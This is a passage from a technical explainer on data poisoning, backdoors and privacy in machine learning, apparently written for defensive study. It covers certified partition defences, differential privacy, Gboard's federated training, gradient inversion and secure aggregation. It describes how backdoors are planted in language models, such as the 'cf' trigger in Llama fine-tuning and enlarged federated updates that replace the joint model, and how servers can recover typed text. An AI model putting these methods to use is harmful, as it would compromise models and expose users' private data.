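| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

Digits are so easy to classify that a model can learn something from 20 examples, and the vote corrects most of its mistakes. CIFAR-10 is harder. Ordinary networks classify about 90 per cent of its pictures correctly, so splitting the data into 50 parts lowers accuracy by about 20 points. The resulting guarantee covers nine poisoned pictures out of 50,000. The smallest attack in the SPECTRE tests on the same dataset used 125, which the vote might well defeat but the certificate doesn't cover.

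Partitioning reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can only change labels. All the models can then learn general visual features from the whole set of unlabelled pictures, and only the labels need to be divided. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and for half of the pictures the result was guaranteed to withstand up to 392 false labels. It offers no guarantee against an attacker who can also alter the pictures.

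Later work has improved the original scheme only moderately. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each sample to several models in a fixed pattern, which makes the certificates larger. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round, in which all the models choose between the two leading classes. The second round raised the share of CIFAR-10 images with a correct and guaranteed answer by up to 4.7 percentage points over the 2022 method.

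*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean samples to learn, no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N. Partitioning comes close to that limit. Each part needs about n samples, so there can be about N/n parts, and an attacker has to corrupt about half of them. If the conjecture is true, any large improvement would have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

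### Partitions for privacy and deletion

Because each record reaches only one model, this division helps with two other problems. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used it to protect privacy in PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). The developer divides the private data among separate "teacher" models and adds random noise to each class's vote count before picking the winner. Removing one person's record changes at most one teacher's vote, which is a small enough change for the noise to hide.

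The noise rarely changes the result when the teachers agree. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 votes reverses a result of 60 to 30 only about 2 per cent of the time, but it reverses a result of 46 to 44 about 44 per cent of the time. A later version of PATE therefore answers only when the leading class has enough votes.

Every answer from the teachers still leaks a little information, so the developer can ask them only a limited number of questions. In PATE, the teachers label a set of public pictures, a "student" model trains on those labels, and the developer releases only the student. People can then query the student as often as they like without weakening the guarantee, because DP is immune to post-processing. However, the developer needs suitable public data.

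PATE also resists backdoors. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) put a trigger on half of the training pictures in one class and gave them another class's label. On CIFAR-10 this is 2,500 pictures, far more than any certificate in the table covers. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. PATE was effective against it, which Razmi and colleagues attribute to the division among teachers. Another likely reason is that the student learns only from public pictures, which don't contain the trigger unless the attacker can alter them too. The result also depended heavily on how many votes the leading class needed.

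Partitioning the training data also reduces the computation needed to delete a record. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), which trains a separate model on each part of the data. If someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer removes it and retrains only the model that used it. SISA also saves copies of each model during training, so the developer can resume from the last copy made before the record was used. Unlike approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights of a finished model, SISA is certain to remove the record's influence.

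SISA saves less work when many deletion requests arrive together. With 50 parts, one deletion means retraining one model. But 50 random deletions would affect about 32 models, so the developer would have to redo nearly two-thirds of the training. More parts would help, with the same loss of accuracy as before.

For any of these purposes, a developer has to divide the data before training. In an ordinary model, every record may have influenced every weight, so the developer can't separate the weights by record afterwards. Dividing the data only for the last stage of training isn't enough if all the models start from a shared model already trained on the poisoned or private records.

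### The difficulty with language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains why the certificate doesn't carry over directly to text. A language model chooses one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Suppose the models vote strongly for "2.3g" as the amount of a chemical when the sentence so far is "Add". If an attacker can change that first word to "Pipette", all the later votes may change as well, and their certificates no longer apply.

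Requiring every token to stay the same is also too strict, since many wording changes are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish two guarantees. Stability means an attacker can't change the output at all, and validity means an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. In the vote of 60 to 30, 16 changed votes are enough to make the second choice win. A harmful token with no votes would need 31 changed votes, because it has to overtake both leaders.

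They applied this to fine-tuning by training a separate model on each part of the data. In one test, they could guarantee that an AI agent would not make a particular harmful call to a software tool even if an attacker had altered up to 0.5 per cent of the dataset. In another, which trained models on people's preferences between answers, they could guarantee that the first eight tokens would stay the same. Voting also cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent.

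These guarantees cover only the data that the developer divided. The models all start from the same pretrained weights, so poison in the pretraining data could affect all the votes. Running the defence also takes a lot of computation, because every model has to process the text for each new token. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the delay by fine-tuning only part of each model, but this weakened the guarantees.

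Dividing the pretraining data would be far harder. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, all in agreement. The largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would leave each with 520 million, enough for about 26 million parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Each model would be less than a quarter of the size of the smallest GPT-2. A vote among 500 such models probably could not replace the original model, and the developer would have to run all of them for every token.

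### Differential privacy as a limit on poison

A developer who wants a single model can turn to DP. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what it guarantees against poison. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the training method, but can't predict the random noise. Let the cost J be a positive number that measures how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. If training is private with a given ε and δ = 0, an attacker who changes k records can't reduce the cost below

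e^(−k × ε) × J

This follows from the group privacy property of DP. To reduce the cost by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε records. A tenfold reduction requires changing at least 24 records when ε = 0.1, but only two when ε = 2. The guarantee is weaker when δ > 0, because the lower bound on the cost reaches zero after a finite number of changes.

Each poisoned sample reduces the winner's lead in a vote by at most two. Under differential privacy, each one multiplies the limit on the attacker's success by e^ε, so the guarantee becomes meaningless after far fewer poisoned samples than in a vote, unless ε is very small.

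Google pretrained the language model *VaultGemma* with DP, using an epsilon of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose that without poison, the trained model would obey a certain trigger with a probability of 0.1 per cent. The table shows how high that probability could rise under the guarantee. Delta is too small to affect the figures.

| Poisoned sequences | Factor | Upper limit on the probability |
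|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 403 | 40% |
| 4 | 2,981 | No limit |

The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor contain about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill 410 sequences. If the documents were scattered through the training data, each would usually overlap two or three sequences, so about 660 sequences would contain some poison. Even for 410 sequences, the factor has 357 digits.

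A developer who knows how the model was trained can calculate a tighter limit for small groups. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) shows how to compute a guarantee for several records from the amount of noise and the sampling rate. The general rule must hold for every private procedure, so it is unlikely to be exact for any particular one. For VaultGemma, a direct calculation might still give a useful limit for four sequences or somewhat more.

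It couldn't do so for 410. VaultGemma's training used each sequence about four times, so 410 sequences would have appeared in batches about 1,700 times. In the worst case, each appearance would push the weights in the same direction by the full clipping limit, C, for a total of 1,700 × C. The noise in that direction, added up over 100,000 steps, has a standard deviation of

0.614 × C × √100,000 ≈ 194 × C

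The total push would be nearly nine times as large, so the noise could not hide it.

This doesn't show that the attack would succeed. Gradients from real poisoned documents don't all point in the same direction, and they shrink as the model learns the planted behaviour. Ma and colleagues attacked simple private models, such as logistic regression, and found that altering 10 of 317 training points had little effect. Attacks that altered more points worked better, but even the best did less damage than the theory allows. They couldn't tell whether the theory overstates the possible damage or their attacks were too weak.

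### Tests of clipping and noise

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested clipping and noise separately, without requiring a meaningful privacy guarantee. They had noticed that poisoned samples tend to produce gradients that are larger than those of clean samples and point in different directions. Clipping should reduce the difference in size, and noise should obscure the difference in direction.

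Clipping worked well against an attack that uses a single poisoned sample. The attacker adds one correctly labelled but subtly altered sample to the data a developer uses to retrain a finished model, so that the model misclassifies a chosen input. On a dataset of shopping records, strict clipping reduced the attack's success rate from 47 to 9 per cent, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the rate from 50 to 21 per cent, but the model lost 48 per cent of its accuracy. Combining clipping with noise gave the same protection while reducing accuracy by 15 per cent.

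Clipping alone failed once the attacker could add more samples. On the shopping records, the success rate stayed above 94 per cent at every clipping limit, although the average number of poisoned samples needed rose from about one to more than five. Clipping kept each poisoned gradient small, but several in the same batch added up. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to 7 per cent and raised the average number of samples needed to about 27, but it cut the model's accuracy by three-quarters.

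Neither method helped against the strongest attack meant to reduce overall accuracy. When the poison equalled 40 per cent of the clean data, an ordinary model lost 18 per cent of its accuracy and a strictly clipped one lost 22 per cent. Hong and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because its poison was thousands of copies of the same few pictures.

Another experiment tested whether a developer could add the defence late. Using clipping and a little noise only when retraining an ordinary model reduced the success rate of the single-sample attack from 47 to 18 per cent. Using them only in the original training gave almost the same result, 17 per cent. A developer who downloads a model can therefore gain some protection against poison in the new data by using them in retraining. The experiment didn't test whether private retraining removes poison that the model has already learned.

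#### A backdoor in a private language model

These experiments used small models. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested a backdoor on a three-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.2 3B. They used DP-SGD to fine-tune it on 67,349 examples to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In some examples, they inserted the meaningless word "cf" as a trigger and set the label to the one they wanted the trigger to produce. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

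| Poisoned examples | Without DP | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

DP-SGD almost completely stopped an attack with 67 poisoned examples, even though its formal guarantee gives no useful bound at that number. With an epsilon of 1, the factor for 67 records is e⁶⁷, a 30-digit number. The protection was gone by 3,367 examples. Waheed and colleagues suggest that a few dozen poisoned examples are outliers, which clipping and noise suppress, while thousands form a group large enough for the model to learn from like any other. The defence reduced accuracy by at most 2 points with an epsilon of 8 and by up to 7.6 points with an epsilon of 1.

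ONION, a simpler defence, did better against large amounts of this poison. It deletes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context, and the researchers applied it both to the training data and to the finished model's inputs. It kept the attack's success rate at about 8 per cent however many examples they poisoned, and lowered accuracy by about two points. But ONION works because "cf" is out of place in a film review, and an attacker could choose a trigger that reads naturally, whereas DP-SGD doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like.

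Private training may also fail against poison designed to reveal a secret in the training data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), such an attack still worked on a small GPT-2 trained with DP-SGD when the noise was low.

The film-review test is encouraging for VaultGemma, but it involved fine-tuning a model to choose between two labels. Nobody appears to have repeated the 250-document attack on a model pretrained with DP, and the result could go either way. The 410 poisoned sequences would be a far smaller share of VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences than 67 reviews are of 67,349, but Souly and colleagues found that the share hardly matters in ordinary training.

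## Google's keyboard: federated training on users' phones

Partitioned training and VaultGemma's method both use training data that the developer has already collected. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, suggests the next word as someone types. The best text for training it is what people type on their phones, which includes private messages. Google trains Gboard's models by federated learning, in which phones send model updates, instead of text, to a server. Because updates can still reveal the text, Google has added secure aggregation, differential privacy (DP) and, most recently, special hardware.

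### Federated averaging

Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017. It trains a model in rounds. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) describe how a round works:

1. The server picks hundreds or thousands of phones from those available at the time. To be available, a phone must meet conditions such as charging and being on Wi-Fi.
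2. Each of these phones downloads the current model.
3. The phone trains the model on its own user's text, taking one gradient step for each small batch.
4. The phone subtracts the weights it downloaded from its new weights and sends the difference, its update, to the server.
5. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 and three phones end up with 0.53, 0.49 and 0.54. They send the changes, +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, which average +0.02, so the next round starts from 0.52. Phones take several steps per round so that training needs fewer rounds and less data transfer. Gboard's next-word models are small by current standards, with about 2 to 4 million weights, because they have to run on a phone.

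### What an update reveals

In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) showed that an update can reveal the words a person typed. They extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app, trained it on sentences from a collection of text messages, and tried to recover the sentences from the resulting update.

The model's last layer has one adjustable value, a bias, for each of the 9,502 words in its vocabulary. Raising a word's bias makes the model more likely to suggest it. If the model gave probability p to the word the user typed next, the gradient for that word's bias is p − 1, which is negative. The gradient for every other word's bias is that word's probability, which is positive. Training moves each bias against its gradient, so it raises the biases of typed words and lowers the rest. The server can therefore find the typed words by listing the biases that went up.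 After training on "learning online is not so private", those six words were the only ones that stood out.

To recover the word order, Suliman and Leith had the updated model build sentences from the recovered words. They kept the sentences that had become much more probable during training. Extra training on the phone made this easier, because the model then fitted the user's sentences more closely. The number of sentences (up to 256), the batch size and the amount of training had little effect on how many words they recovered. Adding noise on the phone also gave little protection, unless there was enough to ruin the model.

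The attack works only if the server can see one person's update, and it can recover only words in the model's vocabulary. A rare surname shows up as a marker for an unknown word.

#### Gradient inversion

Researchers have studied such attacks mostly on images. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues introduced gradient inversion. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image repeatedly until its gradient matches the one the participant sent. Jonas Geiping and colleagues extended the attack to larger images and deeper networks in 2020, partly by favouring smooth images over noisy ones.

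Some networks let an attacker calculate the pictures exactly instead. Suppose the first layer connects every pixel to every neuron, and only one picture in the batch activates a particular neuron. The gradient for that neuron's weights is then the picture multiplied by some number c, and the gradient for its bias is c. If the weight gradients are (0.10, 0.45) and the bias gradient is 0.5, dividing the first by the second gives pixel values of 0.2 and 0.9. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) subtract each recovered picture's contribution from the gradient, which often isolates further pictures. They recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the pictures in batches of up to 128, without interfering with the training. But their attack needs the gradient from a single step and a first layer of this kind, which most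 modern image models don't have.

A dishonest server can create the conditions these attacks need by inserting a suitable layer at the front of the model, or by setting the weights so that each neuron responds to only one picture. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey and evaluation of these attacks, argues that participants could easily detect such changes. That may be optimistic, since *ARES* (2026) describes a dishonest-server attack that handles large batches without changing the model's architecture.

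#### Tests under realistic conditions

Du and colleagues also tested attacks by a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates. The attacks worked well only on pictures smaller than 64 by 64 pixels, in batches of fewer than 30. The reconstructions were unrecognisable once the participant had taken four training steps on its data, and real participants usually take many more.

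Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, favoured the attacker by using one picture, one training step and a known label. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern image models. The researchers conclude that reconstruction "appears improbable" for such models. They did not test dishonest servers or attackers who already have a good idea of what the pictures look like.

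Later results are mixed. *SPEAR++* (2025) presents an exact attack that it describes as robust to both federated averaging and DP noise. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested attacks on image models with 16 pictures per participant. Most attacks became less effective as participants took more training steps, but one that used a generative model kept improving.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that one provider's model weights might let the other reconstruct patient data, and the project was not extended.

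For a keyboard, the results on text matter more than those on pictures. Training for several local steps seems to protect most pictures from an honest server, but it did not protect the words in Suliman and Leith's experiment.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation, a protocol Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, stops the server from seeing any one phone's update. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

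Suppose Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's phones have updates of 3, −1 and 4 for one weight. The phones use arithmetic that wraps around from 99 to 0. Ana and Ben share the mask 57, Ana and Chloe share 20, and Ben and Chloe share 85.

| Phone | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 3 + 57 + 20 | 80 |
| Ben's | −1 − 57 + 85 | 27 |
| Chloe's | 4 − 20 − 85 = −101 | 99 |

The server adds 80, 27 and 99 to get 206, which is 6 on this clock, the same as the sum of 3, −1 and 4. Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the 80 from Ana's phone could have come from any update. A real phone does this for millions of weights. It first rounds its update to whole numbers, and its clock is large enough that the sum of the updates doesn't wrap around. Phones also share pieces of their secrets in advance, so that if one loses its connection, the others can help remove the leftover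 masks.

The sum itself remains visible, and it can reveal sentences from the training data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary participant. Every participant receives the model before and after a round, and can work out the average gradient from the difference. The attacker subtracts its own contribution and uses a language model to propose sentences that the other participants might have trained on. It then checks whether each sentence's gradient is present in the remainder, subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and repeats the search. This recovered up to 80.2 per cent of the sentences exactly, with no false ones. The attack assumes that each participant sends the gradient from a single step and that nobody adds noise, neither of which is true of Gboard's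 current language models.

A dishonest server can also get around the protocol. Suliman and Leith point out that Google runs the system that phones use to exchange keys. Google could therefore invent all but one of the participants in a round, then subtract the fake updates from the sum to recover the real person's update. They also cite an attack in which the server sends different models to different phones.

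Secure aggregation does not reduce memorisation, because the server computes the same average of the phones' updates as it would without it. Google needed differential privacy to protect people's data from users of the finished model.

### Noise that doesn't depend on random sampling

Like VaultGemma's training, DP training on phones uses clipping and noise, but each phone clips its whole update rather than the gradient of one text sequence. The privacy unit is therefore everything on one phone, however much its owner types.

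VaultGemma's guarantee also depends on drawing each batch at random, which Google can't do with phones. Most are available only at night, when their owners charge them, and some are hardly ever available. For an earlier Gboard model, Google used clipping and noise but could not give a formal guarantee.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's solution, an algorithm called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader). In the algorithm's basic form, the model after any round is the starting model plus the sum of all the average updates so far. DP-FTRL groups the rounds into blocks of one, two, four, eight and so on, and the server draws one lot of noise for each block instead of each round. After seven rounds, the sum contains three lots of noise (for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7) instead of seven.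 After eight rounds, one block covers everything, so the sum contains a single lot. After 1,023 rounds it contains ten.

The noise is correlated across rounds because, from round 7 to round 8, the server replaces the three old lots of noise with a new one. Part of the noise in each round therefore cancels noise from earlier rounds.

#### The privacy cost of taking part

Xu and colleagues measure the privacy cost in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a version of DP with one parameter, ρ (rho). As with epsilon, smaller is stronger. For noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

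ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

where Δ is the greatest distance by which one phone can move the results to which the server adds noise. Gboard's noise has a standard deviation of 7 × C in each block, where C is the clipping limit.

In a run of 1,024 rounds, an update belongs to 11 blocks, one of each size from 1 to 1,024. It can move each block's sum by C, so Δ² is 11 × C² and

ρ = 11 / (2 × 49) ≈ 0.11

This calculation holds however the server chose the phone, but the result depends on how often the phone takes part. A phone that takes part twice can move any block containing both of its updates by 2 × C, which counts four times as much as a move of C because the formula squares the distance. If the phone takes part in rounds 1 and 2, ten blocks contain both updates and two contain one each, so ρ is (10 × 4 + 2) / 98, or about 0.43. If it takes part once in each half of the run, only the largest block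 contains both, and ρ falls to about 0.24.

Gboard therefore uses a timer on each phone to stop it from taking part again for a fixed period, which ranged from two to six days for the models that Xu and colleagues report. With 4.21 million phones and 6,500 in each round, the minimum gap between a phone's turns can't exceed about 647 rounds if every round is to be full. For Spanish in Spain, a one-day timer produced a minimum gap of 313 rounds. A six-day timer raised this to 526 and helped to lower ρ from 0.81 to 0.35.

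### More than twenty private models

By 2023 Google had trained and launched more than twenty Gboard language models with DP-FTRL, with values of ρ between 0.2 and 2. It also made DP a requirement for all future ones. The models suggest next words, complete phrases and rank possible corrections. Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke's formula converts ρ into epsilon:

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

For δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a ρ of 0.2 to 2 converts to an epsilon of about 4.5 to 15.6. Using a more exact numerical method, Xu and colleagues calculated an epsilon of 4.49 for their most private model (ρ = 0.25) and 13.69 for their least private (ρ = 1.86). The table shows some of the next-word models, with epsilon calculated from the formula.

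| Language | Phones (millions, estimated) | Rounds | Most times one phone took part | Smallest gap (rounds) | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 | 14.9 |
| German | 3.24 | 930 | 4 | 212 | 0.48 | 7.1 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| English (US) | 13 | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 | 12.3 |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 | 1,360 | 2 | 622 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
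| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 | 6.9 |

Portugal has the weakest guarantee because it had the fewest phones, so each had to take part in training more often. An epsilon of 13.69 lets one phone's data multiply the probability of a result by up to about 880,000, which is little formal protection. VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 is much lower, but it covers a single text sequence rather than everything on a person's phone.

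In five European languages, the private networks replaced simpler models based on counts of word sequences, and the share of suggestions that matched what people typed rose by 8 to 12 per cent. In US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the private networks did about as well as the non-private networks they replaced.

The large number of phones per round made this possible. A model trained with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 was about as good as one trained with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7, because the noise in the averaged update was the same. But ρ falls with the square of the multiplier, so if phones take part equally often, the second model's ρ is about 168 times lower. A company with a few thousand users could not train with that many phones per round.

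Google also pretrained the models on C4, a public collection of web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training on users' phones. With fewer rounds, each phone has fewer chances to take part, which reduces the privacy loss. But the people who wrote the web text get no protection, the objection Tramèr and colleagues raised to private fine-tuning.

Only two of the models, those for English in the US and Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation. Secure aggregation slowed training noticeably, especially with so many phones in each round.

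#### New words

A fixed vocabulary gives some protection, since a model can't suggest a telephone number or surname outside it. But Google has to add words that people have started to use, without collecting private ones. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the phone itself adds the randomness.

The server builds common words one character at a time. If many people have typed words that start with "COV", a phone whose user typed "COVID-19" may report only "COVI". The phone hides this beginning in a random list of possible beginnings. With Gboard's settings and a million possible beginnings, the list has 46 entries and includes the true one about half the time. Each report has an epsilon of 10 when it leaves the phone, and about 0.3 once the server has combined it with the others.

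That smaller figure covers one word, but a person may contribute up to 60. Applying the group rule to all 60 gives an epsilon of about 19 and a much larger delta. In a test with 15 million US users, the method found new words, including "dragonborn" and "srry", that together made up 16.8 per cent of everything people typed that wasn't in the vocabulary.

### Whom the user must trust

In the language models trained with DP-FTRL, Google's server adds the noise, so the privacy guarantee holds only if it does so correctly. Without secure aggregation, the server also receives every phone's update in readable form. Zhang and colleagues write that the server combines the updates immediately and doesn't log them, and that access controls and code reviews enforce this. Users could not check any of this, because they could inspect the program on their own phones, with considerable effort, but not the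 one on Google's server.

Each phone could add enough noise to protect its own update, but the model would be less accurate. If 6,500 phones each added noise with a standard deviation of 7 × C, the noise in the sum would be about 81 times (√6,500) as large as when the server adds it once. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes a compromise in which each participant adds a small share of the noise. Here each phone would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09 × C, and the shares would combine to 7 × C in the sum. A share that small can't hide one phone's update, so this works only with secure aggregation, which depends on an honest exchange of keys.

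### Trusted hardware

Google's latest system replaces some of this trust with hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a server that keeps its memory secret even from the server's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage et al., 2024) proposed using these environments for federated learning. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) reports that Gboard now trains models this way.

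The phone now encrypts its training data and uploads it instead of training on it locally. The upload includes a policy that names the exact programs allowed to process the data. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists both the policy and the software that manages the decryption keys. That software and the training program both run in protected hardware, and the software releases the keys only to a program named in the policy. The training program adds the DP noise before any result leaves the protected hardware. Its code is published, so anyone can check whether it does this correctly.

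This reverses the original idea of federated learning, that the data never leaves the phone. In 2024 Google's researchers proposed redefining federated learning around people's control over who may process their data and how.

Having all the uploads in one place also improves the privacy guarantee, because the program can schedule them so that each is used equally often and at the widest possible intervals. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of times any phone took part fell from eight to three, and the minimum gap between a phone's appearances rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. Google has also replaced the fixed blocks of DP-FTRL with patterns of correlated noise that it calculates for each schedule.

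Daly and colleagues tested the resulting English model on millions of users. Its ρ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the previous model, so epsilon fell from about 8.3 to 4.7 by the formula above. People typed as fast as before and corrected about as many words. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

Users must now trust AMD and Intel, which make the chips, and trust that someone competent has read the published code. The hardware can also leak information. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) of Google identified side channels in the company's own platform. Side channels are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as how long it takes. An insider could have used them to get around the DP guarantee.

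#### Larger models

The models trained this way are still small. The largest that Daly and colleagues report has 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) sketches a prototype for training large language models on the same principle, since phones would no longer have to compute the gradients. Daly and colleagues say training much larger models efficiently may require graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines.

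Apple has used its own federated learning system for speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard. For large language models, Apple and Google use protected servers (Private Cloud Compute and Private AI Compute) mainly to answer requests that are too demanding for a phone. These servers protect what a person sends to the model but not the data used to train it.

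## Malicious participants in federated training

Secure aggregation and differential privacy (DP) protect people from the server operator and from users of the finished model. A federated system also has to cope with dishonest participants, who can send the server any update they like.

### One enlarged update

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one participant could plant a backdoor in a single round. Averaging normally makes this difficult. Suppose ten phones take part in a round, and the attacker needs to raise a certain weight in the joint model from 0.50 to 0.80. The attacker's phone sends the difference, +0.30. If the other nine send changes close to zero, the average is about +0.03 and the weight rises only to about 0.53.

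But the attacker can multiply the update by ten and send +3.00. The average is then +0.30, and the weight becomes 0.80. With m phones in the round, a joint model G and a backdoored model X, an update of

m × (X − G)

replaces the joint model with the attacker's. This works best late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel out.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated two tasks. In the first, 100 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the classifier to label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. In the second, about 83,000 Reddit users trained a next-word model, with 100 taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Ordinary photos of green cars or text typed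 by users can trigger these backdoors without the attacker altering them.

In both tasks, one enlarged update immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100 per cent and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. The rate then fell as honest participants kept training. Backdoors planted early in training faded quickly, while those planted near the end lasted much longer.

Participants who poisoned their data but followed the training procedure were far less effective than those who enlarged their updates. In the picture task, an attacker using only poisoned data needed 20 per cent of the participants to match what 1 per cent achieved with enlarged updates. In the Reddit task, eight people (0.01 per cent) achieved an average success rate of 50 per cent with enlarged updates. Data poisoning required 2.5 per cent of participants, or about 2,000 people, according to the paper's results section,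 although its introduction gives 400.

### Alternatives to the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that, under any weighted average, one participant who knows the other updates can produce any result by cancelling them and adding the desired one. They proposed Krum, a rule that picks a single update instead of averaging.

Let m be the number of participants and f the largest number that may be hostile. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the smallest total. It ignores more distant updates because two attackers could otherwise cooperate, one sending an extreme update to shift the centre of the whole group and the other sending an update at the new centre. The proof requires m to be greater than 2f + 2, so tolerating one attacker takes at least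 five participants.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two aggregation rules that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

Suppose four honest participants send changes of 1, 2, 4 and 7 for one weight, and an attacker sends 100. The four honest changes average 3.5.

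| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 114 / 5 | 22.8 |
| Median | The middle value | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | (2 + 4 + 7) / 3 | 4.3 |
| Krum | 2 has the smallest total, 1² + 2² = 5 | 2 |

Yin and colleagues also worked out how much damage remains. Suppose each of m participants has n training examples and a share α of the participants is hostile. For simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, the error of the trimmed mean is roughly proportional to

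α/√n + 1/√(n × m)

and no method can do substantially better. The second term is ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as more people join. The first is the effect of the attackers, and it doesn't shrink unless their share falls or each participant has more data.

#### When honest participants differ

Both sets of proofs assume that all honest data comes from the same distribution, which isn't true of what people type. Suppose the 100 in the example came from an honest person who writes in Welsh while the others write in English. The median, trimmed mean and Krum would give the same results as before, and the model would learn almost nothing from that person.

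Robust aggregation rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that using the median lowered their next-word model's accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules on CIFAR-10 images divided unevenly among 1,000 participants. The plain average and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6 per cent accuracy, the median 84.2 and Krum 46.9.

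Varied data also helps an attacker get past Krum. It scatters honest updates widely, so a backdoored model close to the current joint model can have the nearest neighbours. In a test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues with 1,000 participants in a round, Krum was very likely to choose the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the participants. The attacker didn't need to enlarge the update, because Krum selects one model instead of averaging them.

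### Attacks within normal variation

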